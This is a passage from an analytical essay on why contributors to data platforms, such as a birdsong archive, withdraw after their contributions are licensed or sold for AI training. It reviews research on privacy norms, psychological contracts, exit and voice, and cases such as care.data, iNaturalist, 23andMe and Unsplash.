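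A platform may not be able to guess its contributors' views either. For *Diminished or Just Different?*, Martin (2012) asked 831 people at one institution, about half of them undergraduates, to judge *vignettes*, short invented scenes whose details the researcher varies at random. In each scene, a male student passed on information about someone, such as their housing plans for the next term or an embarrassing medical condition. He might have been told it willingly, overheard it or obtained it by coercion, and the setting was either a varsity athletic team or a randomly assigned student group. Respondents gave 21,187 ratings of these disclosures, from 0 (expected) to 4 (wrong).

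The insiders, men who spent many hours a week on varsity teams, judged the team scenes the same whether or not the student had coerced the information out of someone. Among women who had never played a sport, coercion multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 4.5. The insiders still had privacy norms, with an average rating of 2.84 for the team scenes against 3.16 for those women, but they weighed different factors. Martin concluded that people outside a community have trouble working out its norms.

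Sex may explain part of what Martin attributes to being an insider. Coercion raised the odds 3.3 times among women on varsity teams but only 1.9 times among men who had never played, although the women knew team life far better. Martin also chose these four groups after other ways of dividing the respondents had fitted the data badly. Still, the study gives a company's managers some reason to doubt their own sense of what recordists will tolerate, especially if none of the managers records birds.

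### Which secondary uses people accept

In *Privacy Governance for Institutional Trust*, Martin (2019) later asked what kind of benefit makes a secondary use acceptable, and distinguished a *reciprocal exchange*, which benefits the person whose data is used, from a *general exchange*, which benefits a wider community. The examples involved data brokers, companies that assemble profiles of people from many sources and usually have no direct dealings with them.

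In the first of three studies, three groups rated more than two dozen uses of data on a scale from −100 to +100. One group of 260 rated how appropriate each use was, another of 269 how much it would benefit them, and a third of 252 how much it would benefit a larger community. The average use scored −21 for appropriateness. Preventing credit card fraud scored fairly well on both kinds of benefit, while finding recruits for a for-profit university scored badly on both. Academic research scored well for benefit to the community, and tailored product searches scored well for benefit to the individual. Uses with higher benefit scores also scored higher for appropriateness.

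For the second study, Martin added ad placement to these four uses and wrote vignettes about brokers. Nearly 2,000 people each read 40 vignettes and rated how much they trusted the broker in each one. The vignettes also varied in how the broker looked after the data. The table gives the results, in points of trust, for brokers that specialised in one use.

| Feature of the vignette | Effect on trust |
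|---|---|
| *Use, compared with placing ads* | |
| Preventing credit card fraud | +24.9 |
| Academic research | +20.4 |
| Tailoring product searches | +3.5 |
| Finding recruits for a for-profit university | −11.7 |
| *Safeguard, compared with a privacy notice* | |
| Data that cannot identify anyone | +12.3 |
| Audit by an accounting firm | +9.7 |
| Certified data professional | +5.4 |
| Review board | +3.4 |

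The broker's use of the data affected trust more than any safeguard did. Uses that served the community raised trust much more than uses that served only the individual. Reading about brokers also seemed to lower people's trust in the internet in general. People who had rated vignettes gave websites an average trust rating of about −20, while a comparison group that had not rated any gave an average of +12.

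In the third study, Martin gave 1,014 Americans 30 cents of real money in each round of a game. They could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it grew to 90 cents, which the partner could split evenly or keep. Participants learned beforehand what the partner did with other people's data. When an accounting firm audited the partner, 65 per cent passed the money in the first round if the data went to fraud prevention or academic research, and 58 per cent if it went to marketing. With roughly 200 people in each group, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for an effect on behaviour is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on opinions.

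These findings suggest that Joan's fellow members would mind a deal with a conservation charity much less than one with an advertising firm, but they don't show that shared norms are the reason. Martin measured how much benefit people saw in each use, so a social exchange theorist who counts benefits to others as a return could explain the same results. The respondents also hadn't given anything to the brokers, whereas Joan gave her site nine years of recordings.

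### The terms that people accepted

The company can reply that Joan ticked the box. This reply is strong if she read and understood the licensing clause, and even stronger where contributors post everything under an open licence, as on Stack Overflow.

Few people are well informed when they accept a privacy notice. Martin's 2015 article cites research showing that the notices take an unrealistic amount of time to read, that users have trouble finding them, and that people tend to assume they contain the protections they already expect. Someone who clicks "accept" on that assumption has not knowingly given up those protections. Martin describes several companies whose practices arguably complied with their notices but still provoked lawsuits or hostile articles. One was the phone company Verizon, which mined its customers' calls and browsing to show businesses where people went and what they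 bought.

Experiments give similar results. *Do Privacy Notices Matter?* (Martin, 2016) reports that people trusted a website less when it broke informal privacy norms, even if its privacy notice allowed what it did. Mentioning a formal notice also lowered trust. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2022), most managers expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure, but a formal notice made customers less trusting and less interested in buying, much as bulletproof glass in a shop can make people feel unsafe.

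Explicit consent seems to change what people regard as a violation. Three studies in *Perceived Privacy Violation* (2019) examined companies that passed on customers' data. Explicit consent set people's expectations better than implied consent, both before and after they learned that the data had been passed on. This finding is compatible with social-contract theory, which accepts that consent matters but denies that a clause nobody reads amounts to consent.

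This evidence shows that people feel wronged, but not whether they have been, since most people might disapprove of a practice for bad reasons. The moral argument depends on how the company acquired the archive. Its sign-up page described the collection as a resource for birdwatchers and researchers, and members kept adding to it on that understanding. The company encouraged this belief and benefited from it for years, so it can't fairly fall back on a clause that it had every reason to think members had not read. Martin argues similarly that firms that benefit from what people disclose to them have an obligation to respect the norms of the community. The argument would be weaker if the company had mentioned AI licensing prominently from the beginning, and it hardly applies to members who joined after the newsletter.

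### From a wrong to withdrawal

Someone who has been wronged has a reason to withdraw, but she may have better reasons to stay, so whether people act on such a reason is an empirical question. In *Breaching the contract?*, Kruikemeier, Boerman and Bol (2019) surveyed a representative Dutch panel in April 2016 (1,222 respondents) and again in November (1,060). They inferred how reliable each person thought the social contract was, without asking about it directly, from the person's concern about privacy, trust in online companies, and sense of how risky it was to share personal data. They then used a statistical procedure to sort people with similar answers into five groups. The scores below run from 1 to 7.

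| Group | Share | Concern | Trust | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Wary | 28.0% | 5.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Highly concerned | 20.6% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Carefree | 4.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Ambivalent | 4.7% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

In both surveys, people reported how often they had protected themselves, for example by refusing to give a company information or by going to a physical shop instead of buying online. After adjusting for how cautious each person had been in April, Kruikemeier and colleagues found that the highly concerned were more cautious in November than the neutral group, by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The wary and the ambivalent were also more cautious than the neutral group, but chance could explain both differences. Only the result for the highly concerned held up in a further check.

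The study offers modest support for the claim that a broken contract makes people withdraw. It found that anxious shoppers take more precautions, which nearly any theory would predict, and participants did not have to say that a particular company had broken a particular rule. In separate tests of concern, trust and risk, only concern predicted behaviour.

*The penalty for privacy violations* (Martin, 2018) comes closer to measuring the effect of a breach, although it measures trust rather than withdrawal. In vignettes about websites, secondary use of people's information lowered trust directly. It also made the site's ability and integrity contribute less to trust, so a good reputation helped a company less after a violation. If the same holds for Joan's site, running it well will not win members back as readily as it won them at first.

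### care.data, a lawful use that failed

England's care.data programme tested whether legal authority is enough to make a use of data legitimate, because it had more such authority than almost any website. General practitioners (GPs) hold the fullest medical records of most people in England. In 2013 NHS England planned to copy coded information from every GP practice, including diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals, to a central body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre. Each patient's data would include their NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex, but not their name. The Centre would link the data to hospital records and release it, mostly with identifying details removed or disguised, to health service planners, researchers and some companies. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed the Centre to require GPs to supply the data without their patients' consent, though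 ministers promised that patients could opt out.

NHS England told the public about the programme in a leaflet sent to every household in January 2014. The leaflet contained no opt-out form and advised people to speak to their practice. In a BBC poll the next month, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. When the trade magazine *Pulse* surveyed nearly 400 GPs, about four in ten said they would opt out as patients. In February NHS England postponed the programme for six months. Days later, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Centre's predecessor had supplied 13 years of hospital data, covering 47 million patients, to a society of actuaries, which had used it to help insurers set prices.

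Parliament then restricted the Centre to releasing data for purposes connected with health and care. But the Centre admitted that it had not acted on opt-out requests from about 700,000 people who did not want it to pass on information that identified them. A trial in a few areas stalled, and in July 2016 the government closed care.data, on the day that the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, published a review recommending a simpler opt-out. A national opt-out followed in 2018. In 2021 the government tried to collect GP data again, but postponed the plan indefinitely after more than a million people opted out in a single month.

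care.data changed who would receive the things patients had told their doctors, and why, and Martin treats such changes as a breach of the social contract. It had not made patients' care worse or taken away anything they received in return for their data. Social exchange theory can still explain part of the reaction, because people who heard about the insurers had reason to fear harm. The programme failed because GPs, campaigners and eventually ministers would not defend it, not because patients withdrew en masse. Most patients never opted out, but many had not heard of the programme, so their silence is not evidence that they accepted it.

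### Social licence

Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015 that care.data failed because it had legal authority but lacked a *social licence*. The idea comes partly from the sociologist Everett Hughes, who observed that society allows certain occupations to do what others may not, such as surgeons cutting people open. This permission depends on the public continuing to believe that the occupation uses it properly. Society's expectations of an activity can likewise go further than the law, and an organisation that meets only the legal requirements may face constant challenge.

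Carter and colleagues took three conditions for a social licence from earlier work on medical research: people must see the research as reciprocal, non-exploitative, and serving the public good. They thought care.data fell short because its assurances were inadequate, it conflicted with GPs' traditional duty to keep confidences, and people were uncertain that it served the public good.

Consent is one person's agreement to a particular use, usually given at a recorded moment, whereas a social licence is unsigned approval from the public as a whole. A use can have a social licence without individual consent. England's cancer registry, for example, has long collected patients' details without asking each of them, and has met relatively little opposition. A use can also lack a social licence when everyone has consented, as when thousands of users click through terms that later cause an outcry.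 Consent lets a contributor refuse on her own behalf, while under a social licence her objection is one opinion among many. A platform that relies on public approval could therefore still wrong the minority who never wanted their work used.

No register shows whether an organisation has a social licence, so an analyst can easily conclude from a scandal that the licence was missing, and then use its absence to explain the scandal. Carter and colleagues partly avoid this circular reasoning by drawing their conditions from earlier research. A better test would be to judge a programme against those conditions before anyone knows how the public will react.

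### Where the two accounts disagree

Platforms often make deals to share data without paying contributors or asking their permission. Both theories predict that some contributors will then withdraw, so a drop in uploads after such a deal cannot show which theory is right. Researchers need cases in which a platform pays contributors without asking them, or asks them but doesn't pay.

| What the company does | Social exchange predicts | Social contract predicts |
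|---|---|---|
| Pays members but does not ask them | Most stay if the payment is large enough | Members who think the use improper still object |
| Asks, wins agreement and pays nothing | Some resent the company's one-sided gain | Most accept the deal |
| Gives the archive away for a use that members think improper | Little reaction unless members expect harm | Members object although nobody made money |
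| Sells the archive for a use that members think proper and keeps the fee | Complaints about the fee | Few complaints |

The theories differ most clearly when a company pays contributors without getting their permission. In the earlier example, uploading was worth 0 to Joan after the newsletter, and her best alternative was worth 1. A payment worth 2 for each recording would make uploading the better choice, so according to the exchange formula she would start again. On the contract account, the payment doesn't give the company the permission it failed to get. Joan might take the money as compensation for the old recordings and still refuse to post new ones until the company promises to ask.

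The theories also differ about who will object. According to social exchange theory, a newcomer with no recordings in the archive has lost nothing, though she may trust the company less with her own. A contract theorist would expect her to object on behalf of the others if she shares the site's norms. Emerson's theory predicts that the members with the best alternatives will leave first, whereas a contract theorist would expect the first to leave to be those who care most about the site's purpose. On many sites these will be the same people, because someone who has recorded birds for nine years is likely to be welcome elsewhere and attached to the site's purpose.

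The predictions overlap more if each theory is stretched. An exchange theorist can count being consulted as a return, and a contract theorist can say that fair payment is one of the site's norms. A researcher could limit this by asking members, before any deal, which uses they would accept and how much they would want to be paid for each. Some members will probably refuse certain uses at any price. If the company goes ahead with those uses and pays them anyway, they have no new reason to be angry under exchange theory. Under the contract account, the payment may make matters worse, because it shows that the company knew the recordings belonged to someone and still did not ask.

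## How a broken expectation turns into withdrawal

Both theories explain why Joan might withdraw, but not what happens between her reading the newsletter and acting on it. Two members can read the same announcement, and one will delete everything while the other keeps recording birds. Employment researchers have studied this interval most closely, because employees also rely on unwritten understandings. In their account, a person notices a change, compares it with what they thought the organisation owed them, and works out who is to blame. They may then feel betrayed, lose trust and give less, but the sequence can stop at any point.

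### What the company seemed to owe

The organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau (1989) redefined the *psychological contract* as one person's belief about mutual obligations. Earlier writers had mostly used the term for an understanding shared by an employer and its workers. Rousseau called obligations that grow out of a pattern of dealings between two parties *implied contracts*. The norms that social contract theorists describe are closer to implied contracts.

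Two members of Joan's site can therefore have different psychological contracts with the same company. Joan believes the company promised to keep her recordings for birdwatchers and researchers. Another member, a retired teacher, thinks it owes him only a free site that doesn't lose his files. The AI deal breaks Joan's contract but not his. The managers may believe they owed members only a working website, and if so, they can sincerely deny breaking any promise.

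A psychological contract covers only what a person believes the other party promised, in words or by its conduct. Joan may have expected a better search page without thinking that the company owed her one. But the sign-up page, and nine years in which the company did nothing else with the archive, give her reason to believe it made a promise about how it would use the archive. A member who had never imagined that anyone would pay for birdsong had no such promise to point to. The theory therefore fits volunteers less neatly than employees, who at least heard promises in a job interview.

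### Noticing and comparing

Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, described how such a belief turns into a sense of betrayal. It starts either when an organisation *reneges*, knowingly failing to do what it promised, or when there is *incongruence*, where the two sides understood the promise differently all along. Joan's company might claim incongruence by arguing that engineers who train bird detectors are researchers.

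A broken expectation doesn't affect contributors until they notice it. If the newsletter had left out the deal, Joan would have kept uploading, although a contract theorist would say that the company had already wronged her. Anyone measuring withdrawal should therefore count from when contributors hear of a deal, which may be months after the company signs it.

Joan then compares what the company has done with what she has done. Morrison and Robinson describe this as a comparison of two ratios, and a person perceives a breach when

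benefits received ÷ benefits promised < contributions made ÷ contributions promised

by a wide enough margin to catch their attention. Suppose Joan thinks the company has kept four of its five promises, while she has labelled every recording as she said she would. Its ratio is 0.8 and hers is 1, so she sees a breach. A member who uploads mislabelled files might score himself at 0.6 and feel that he has little to complain about. Nobody on a website has promised a definite amount, so these numbers can only be rough, and most people probably count their own efforts generously.

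Robinson and Morrison (2000), in *The development of psychological contract breach and violation*, surveyed 147 managers just before they started new jobs and again 18 months later. The managers were more likely to perceive a breach if they had no formal induction, had little contact with the employer before joining, or had earlier employers who broke promises to them. These conditions are common on websites, where joining usually means filling in a form and many contributors have already seen another site sell its archive.

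Managers who had many other job options when they were hired also perceived more breaches. Emerson's theory predicts that people with alternatives will leave first, and this finding suggests that they may also be the first to see a reason to leave. Another possible explanation is that employers make larger promises to the candidates they most want, and larger promises are easier to break.

### Who is to blame

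Morrison and Robinson used *violation* only for the anger and betrayal that often follow a breach. An employee could conclude that the company had broken its word and feel only mild disappointment, perhaps because the company was about to go bankrupt. In a survey of 147 managers, a breach was associated with stronger feelings of violation when managers thought the employer had deliberately broken its word and also felt unfairly treated in the process.

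Bayerl and Jacobs (2022), in *Who is responsible for customers' privacy?*, ran an experiment on blame with 296 people recruited online. Participants visited the website of an invented grocery shop, Henry, which boasted of its privacy standards and mentioned that an advertising agency, AdRoom, helped personalise its service. They registered with personal details and listed their last ten grocery purchases. Each participant then saw one of six fake news items. Two reported that either Henry or AdRoom had deliberately broken its privacy obligations, two reported that one of them had kept its obligations, one reported that hackers had attacked Henry, and one did not mention privacy. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 5 for every group except the one that read about the hack.

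| News item | Henry kept its promises | Feelings of violation | Intention to keep using Henry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry broke its obligations | 1.76 | 4.11 | 1.84 |
| AdRoom broke its obligations | 2.33 | 3.46 | 2.43 |
| Nothing about privacy | 3.25 | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| AdRoom kept its obligations | 3.66 | 2.28 | 3.47 |
| Henry kept its obligations | 4.04 | 1.59 | 3.59 |

AdRoom's misconduct hurt Henry considerably. Bayerl and Jacobs conclude that people make little distinction between the company they deal with and the companies it passes data to. This slightly overstates their results, since participants were noticeably harder on Henry for its own misconduct. But if the AI firm let slip where Joan makes her recordings, she would probably blame the site almost as much as if the site had done so. She might blame it more than participants blamed Henry for AdRoom's misconduct, because Henry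 had told its customers about the agency and Joan had never heard of the AI firm.

Consultants, who are employed by one firm and work for another, react in a similar way. According to Bayerl and Jacobs's summary, Dawson and colleagues (2014) found that a breach by either firm turned consultants against both, but more strongly against their own employer.

Reading that Henry had been hacked raised participants' feelings of violation by 1.12 points compared with the group that read nothing about privacy, but reading about a deliberate breach raised them by 1.89. Participants who read about the hack were also more willing to stay than those who read about the deliberate breach. Participants who learned that Henry had kept its obligations thought better of it, but they were not significantly more likely to stay than those who had read nothing about privacy.

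Participants earned at most 25 cents, had known the shop for a few minutes and only said what they would do. Of the 579 people who responded to the invitation, 257 dropped out before answering a question. The experiment is good evidence that blame depends on intention, but much weaker evidence about how many people would leave a site after nine years.

### From anger to distrust

Sandra Robinson's *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996) was an early test of whether breach reduces trust and whether lost trust reduces what people contribute. Robinson surveyed 125 newly hired managers when they accepted their jobs and again after 18 and 30 months. Those who began with more trust in their employer were less likely to perceive a breach at 18 months. Managers who did perceive one later performed less well, took less part in the life of the organisation and were less inclined to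 stay. Reduced trust and the disappointment of unmet expectations each accounted for part of this link.

In Robinson's study, managers who trusted their employer least at the start lost the most trust after a breach. This seems to conflict with Martin's finding that a good reputation helped a website less once it had misused people's information. Both can be true, because people who trust a company tend to interpret ambiguous events charitably and may never conclude that a breach occurred. If they do, the company's past good conduct counts for less. Robinson relied on managers' own reports of what they were promised and whether the employer delivered, so managers who had become unhappy with the job for other reasons might have remembered more broken promises.

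Although Blau thought that trust grows slowly through small favours, it may shrink faster. Ballinger and Rockmann argue that a single event can suddenly and lastingly change the rules of a relationship, and they quote someone who still vividly remembered a boss's public ridicule 20 years later. If the newsletter is such an event for Joan, good behaviour by the company afterwards may make little difference, because she no longer judges it by adding up favours. In that case, any fall in uploads should come quickly among the angriest members, while those who are merely disappointed would drift away over months.

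Distrust can also extend to companies that did nothing wrong. Pavlou and Gefen (2005), in *Psychological Contract Violation in Online Marketplaces*, studied 404 buyers in eBay's and Amazon's online auctions. Bad treatment by one seller, such as fraud, a late delivery or a misleading description, led buyers to think badly of sellers in general. These buyers trusted the marketplace less and were more alert to risk. Buyers who thought worst of sellers as a group were less likely to suffer a bad deal later, presumably because they chose more carefully. Pavlou and Gefen use "violation" to mean the perception of having been wronged over the terms, which is closer to what Morrison and Robinson call breach.

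Kim and Choi (2010), in *Layoff victim's employment relationship with a new employer in Korea*, found that people whose previous employer had disappointed their hopes of a lasting job trusted the next employer less, depending on whom they blamed. Similarly, if Joan's company sells its archive, a volunteer-run site may have more trouble recruiting her, even though it has sold nothing.

Two further studies examine parts of this chain for online firms. Malhotra, Sahadev and Purani, in *Psychological contract violation and customer intention to reuse online retailers*, surveyed online shoppers and found that violation lowered their intention to return by reducing their trust and satisfaction. *Psychological Contract Violations on Information Disclosure* (2022) studied social media platforms, which are more like Joan's site than shops are. American crowdworkers read two invented scenarios in which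 a platform broke its side of the agreement to different degrees. The breaches changed both their trust in the platform and their attitudes to the safeguards around it. Both studies support the step from breach to distrust, but neither observed anyone leaving.

### From distrust to action

Before people leave a platform they distrust, they have to decide that leaving would help. *No to Facebook but Yes to Amazon* (Tran, Reich and Yuan, 2021), a Marketing Science Institute report containing five studies, starts from the observation that many people deleted Facebook over its handling of data but kept using Amazon, which they thought equally intrusive.

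In the first study, 139 Americans rated twelve real incidents, with the companies' names removed, from 1 (not a privacy violation) to 7 (an extreme one). Incidents in which a company only recorded people averaged 3.4, those in which it used the data to target advertising averaged 5.2, and those in which it shared data with outsiders averaged 6.1. The AI deal would fall into the last group.

The second study asked participants to imagine being a customer of Company A, which had three rivals. Company A either only recorded customers' data, used it to target advertising, or shared it. For some participants, the rivals all treated data as Company A did, and for others the rivals' practices differed. The 385 people who passed an attention check then chose whether to stay with Company A or switch. When the rivals' practices differed, participants were much more likely to switch if Company A shared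 data than if it recorded data or used it for advertising. When all four companies treated data the same way, Company A's practice had no significant effect on whether participants switched.

Tran and colleagues attribute this to a wish to regain control. In the third study, 187 business students first took part in a mock negotiation that put them in a strong or a weak position. Students in the weak position were more likely to leave a company that shared data than one that targeted them, while students in the strong position were about equally likely to leave either. The result is odd because the negotiation had nothing to do with privacy, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

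In the fourth study, 1,022 people tried an invented app, CrowdChkr, that showed how busy public places were. Some then read that it would share their data, and the rest that it would use their data for advertising. They could keep their account, delete it and try a similar app, or delete it and try nothing else. Sharing again produced slightly more switching than advertising, but only where rival apps had different policies. Tran and colleagues left out the 395 people who chose to delete the account and try nothing else, reasoning that they had no interest in such apps, though some of them may have reacted most strongly. The share who chose this option did not depend on which policy they had read, which supports leaving them out. But every participant read about one use or the other, so it is unknown how many would have left an app that did neither.

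For their fifth study, Tran and colleagues collected 3,805 tweets about Facebook or Amazon. Tweets about Facebook sharing data used "you" about four times as often as tweets about its targeted advertising, and there was no such gap for Amazon. The researchers treat "you" and "we" as signs that people are reasserting control. Using these words is very different from closing an account, and the argument is stronger with only the other four studies.

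Birders may be like the customers who could choose between companies that differed, since Xeno-canto asks recordists before sharing their records with GBIF and Joan's site did not ask. The theory predicts that if every site licensed its archive, members would be just as unhappy but fewer would move to another site.

### Breaking one expectation at a time

How members react probably depends on which expectation the company failed to meet. If it breaks a promise to keep the archive for research but shares the fee equally, anyone who cared about the promise will still perceive a breach, and the payment may not soften it. In an experiment on employment, Schaupp (2012) studied people whose relationship with an employer rested on more than pay. They perceived a worse breach when the employer replaced what it had promised with something of a different kind than when it gave them a substitute of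 the same kind. The breach even seemed worse to them than when the employer simply withdrew what it had promised. Joan might take a cheque as a sign that the company had never understood why she posted, but a member who thought of uploading as a small side job would be pleased.

If the company always said it would license the archive, keeping all the money is not strictly a breach unless members believed it owed them a share. They may still resent the deal. Pate (2006), in *The changing contours of the psychological contract*, followed one organisation over time and concluded that changes to who gets what are likely to lead to violation unless managers handle them carefully. But members knew about the licence when they joined, so they are less likely to feel deceived. They will probably complain about the fee and put in less effort, and the company would have trouble tracing either to the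 deal.

The company might instead make no promise about licensing and share the proceeds fairly, but consult nobody. Psychologists studying workplace decisions have repeatedly found that people react worst when the outcome is bad and the procedure is unfair, and that they mind an unfair procedure less when the outcome is good. On that evidence, most members would accept the decision, apart from those who object to the use itself. But the company would have trouble excusing its failure to ask, because a website can easily ask its members, and people will readily conclude that it feared the answer.

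The hardest case for the theory is one in which the company does nothing wrong, but an AI developer copies its whole site with an automated program, against the company's stated wishes and past its technical barriers. The closest comparison is with the people who read that hackers had attacked Henry. They were angry with Henry, though less than if it had acted on purpose. Similarly, Janakiraman and colleagues (2018), as Bayerl and Jacobs report, found that after a real retailer announced a hack, customers kept buying from it but used channels that the hackers had not reached.

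Joan might likewise go on thinking well of the company and still post less. In the formula for uploading, p is the chance that nobody misuses the recording, and p is lower for a recording that anyone can copy, whoever is at fault. She would have good reason to move her wren recordings to a site that only members can enter. She would be withdrawing without any breach by the platform, and nobody could tell from a graph of uploads that she was not protesting against the company. A company that fought the scraper openly might gain some loyalty, although Henry's small reward for good behaviour suggests it would not gain much.

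### iNaturalist, where no data changed hands

When iNaturalist accepted a Google grant in June 2025, many members reacted as if it had sold their records, although the grant did not require it to hand over any. Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's executive director, wrote in the forum thread *What is this* that funders of such grants "get nothing in return" apart from the good feeling of supporting a good cause. iNaturalist only had to build a demonstration, which Loarie said would not go into the site if it did not help. He compared the grant with earlier ones from Microsoft and Amazon that had kept iNaturalist running and non-commercial for nearly 18 years. Google, like anyone else, could already download the photographs that members had released under open licences.

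The secondary use was iNaturalist's own. According to Scientific American, the announcement implied that the tool would draw on comments in which members explain to each other how to tell similar species apart. Someone who wrote such a comment to help a beginner might not want a language model to blend it into a tip for everyone. This is a much smaller change than a sale, and too small to explain the anger.

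Many objections concerned what the organisation stood for. The environmental complaint was partly that generative AI increases demand for rare-earth metals, whose mining damages habitats. One member who admitted to contributing little described the site in *What is this* as a source of truth about the wildlife around them, and feared that AI would fill it with baseless information. Thompson and Bunderson argue in *Violations of principle* that an organisation can owe people commitment to a cause, which they call *ideological currency*, as well as money or support. If members give their time partly because iNaturalist defends nature, then a partnership that seems to harm nature breaks the contract even for those who lose nothing themselves.

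Some of the anger came from a mistake. Another member noted in *What is this* that people kept saying Google would claim the content or the resulting model, and thought these people had misunderstood how charitable grants work. People judge for themselves whether a platform has broken their expectations, so a mistaken judgement can hurt as much as an accurate one until somebody corrects it. Loarie took responsibility for an announcement he called badly handled, and said he was considering making the tool opt-out. *Google bribes iNaturalist to use generative AI* reproduces a post by a member who had thought seriously about deleting their account, and who wrote that a three-hour conversation with him had removed their worries. Scientific American gave no count of deleted accounts, so the case is better evidence of what people regard as a breach than of how many withdraw.

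### Personal data in bankruptcy

Customers of 23andMe paid for a kit, mailed in a saliva sample and received a report on their ancestry or health. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it put its business up for sale, including the genetic data of about 15 million people. The company had disclosed in its privacy statement that personal information might pass to a buyer in a bankruptcy and that the statement would continue to apply, but few customers are likely to have had that clause in mind when they sent in their samples.

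Just before the filing, California's attorney general reminded residents that they could have their data deleted and their samples destroyed, and other states followed. By June, about 1.9 million people, roughly one customer in eight, had asked 23andMe to delete their data. That month, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the sale unless each customer agreed to it. The drug company Regeneron had bid $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policies and continue honouring deletion requests, and the court approved the sale at the end of June.

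Few cases show so many people taking back their data, but not all of them were reacting to the sale. Hackers had obtained data on 6.9 million customers in 2023, and state officials had made deletion unusually easy by publishing step-by-step instructions. Customers also had little to lose by leaving, since most had already read their report, whereas Joan would lose her standing among other birders. But a person can't change their DNA, and it reveals something about relatives who never sent in a sample. In the uploading formula, the harm was therefore large and the value of staying was small, yet seven in eight customers did nothing. Some had probably forgotten that they had an account.

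Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The data at stake was users' conversations, which can be as intimate as medical records. The main organised objection to their sale came from public officials, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that the service would continue and that users' data would go with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

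Bankruptcy makes blame harder to assign. The people running 23andMe's sale chose to include the data, though customers might have seen the sale as bad luck, since nobody supposes the company went bankrupt in order to break its word. Bankruptcy also removes most of the self-interest on which Russell Hardin based trust, because a company selling its assets to repay creditors has little need of its customers' goodwill. The buyer had made no promises to anyone before the sale, so the fight in both cases was about what the buyer would have to promise.

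### Exit, voice, loyalty and quieter responses

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave (*exit*) or complain and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes people less likely to leave and more likely to speak up. So a loyal member of Joan's site writes an angry letter and stays, while a member who stays without complaining may only be resigned.

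The emotion people feel after a breach affects how they respond. In a study of an online auction site's customers, described by Bayerl and Jacobs, Fang and Chiu (2014) found that anger led people to criticise and boycott the site, while dissatisfaction led them to switch to another seller. So a company may hear most from members who feel betrayed and little from those who are only disappointed and leaving. Protest is also harder to quieten when people think the breach was deliberate. In such cases, according to the Institute for PR's summary of research on dissent at work, managers have to offer some form of compensation.

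Exit puts less pressure on a data platform than on the firms Hirschman had in mind. A customer who leaves a shop takes her future spending with her, but if Joan leaves, the company loses only her next recordings, and even deleting the other 200 would not remove the AI firm's copy. The threat of exit is therefore strongest before a sale, when contributors are least likely to know that one is coming. The man who deleted his sounds from Freesound and explained why in the forum combined exit with voice, and his explanation probably affected the site more than the loss of his files did. Most 23andMe customers who asked for deletion used exit alone.

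Many people neither leave nor complain. In 1982, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues, who studied romantic relationships, added a fourth response to exit, voice and loyalty. They called it neglect, in which a person stays but stops making an effort. William Turnley and Daniel Feldman measured all four responses in a 1999 survey of more than 800 managers. Those who reported more broken promises also reported more exit, voice and neglect, and less loyalty. Circumstances such as the availability of a good job elsewhere affected how strongly broken promises were linked to exit, but not to the other responses. A contributor who can't leave a data platform may therefore still put less effort into it.

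On a website, this *quiet reduction* might mean that Joan uploads ten recordings a year instead of twenty, or stops correcting beginners, perhaps without deciding to. The company would see no complaint and no closed account, and could easily blame a wet spring. Loss of care is even harder to detect, because a hastily labeled recording counts as one upload, just like a carefully labeled one.

Finally, a contributor can stay and damage the data they contributed. Some Stack Overflow users, for instance, have replaced their own answers with protests. Defacing a post goes further than deleting it, because it leaves something wrong or useless in its place and reduces the accuracy that made the archive worth buying. It also hurts people who had no part in the deal. If Joan relabelled her marsh warblers as reed warblers, she might spoil the records for the AI firm, unless it had already copied them,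 but she would certainly mislead beginners who came to the site to learn the difference.

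## Measured withdrawal at Unsplash, DeviantArt and the Huffington Post

If Joan uploaded fewer recordings after the newsletter, her company could attribute the drop to the weather. Researchers with years of upload records have tried to separate such causes. They have studied a photo library that released members' pictures for training AI, art sites that introduced AI image generators, and a news site whose owners sold it. The people who read about Henry the grocer only said what they would do, whereas these studies record what contributors did. However, they provide much weaker evidence of why contributors did it.

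### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose Joan's company had licensed only some members' recordings. Members in the deal go from 10 uploads a month to 6, while members outside it go from 10 to 9. The wet spring presumably reduced everyone's uploads by one, so the deal caused the remaining drop of three.

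This reasoning holds only if both groups' uploads would have changed by the same amount without the deal. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups' uploads changed by similar amounts before the deal. This check can miss a problem when one group uploads far more than the other. Suppose that members in the deal had uploaded 20 recordings a month and the others 4, and that a wet spring halved everyone's output. Uploads would fall by ten among members in the deal and by two among the others, and researchers would wrongly attribute a drop of eight to the deal. If both groups' uploads had been steady until the spring, the check would not have revealed the problem.

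### The 25,000 photographs

Unsplash offers about 6 million photographs from some 360,000 contributors. Under its usual licence, anyone may use a picture free of charge, even commercially, without asking or crediting the photographer. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for any use, including training commercial AI. It also offered a dataset covering the whole site, but only to non-commercial researchers who applied. Contributors got no payment and could not opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

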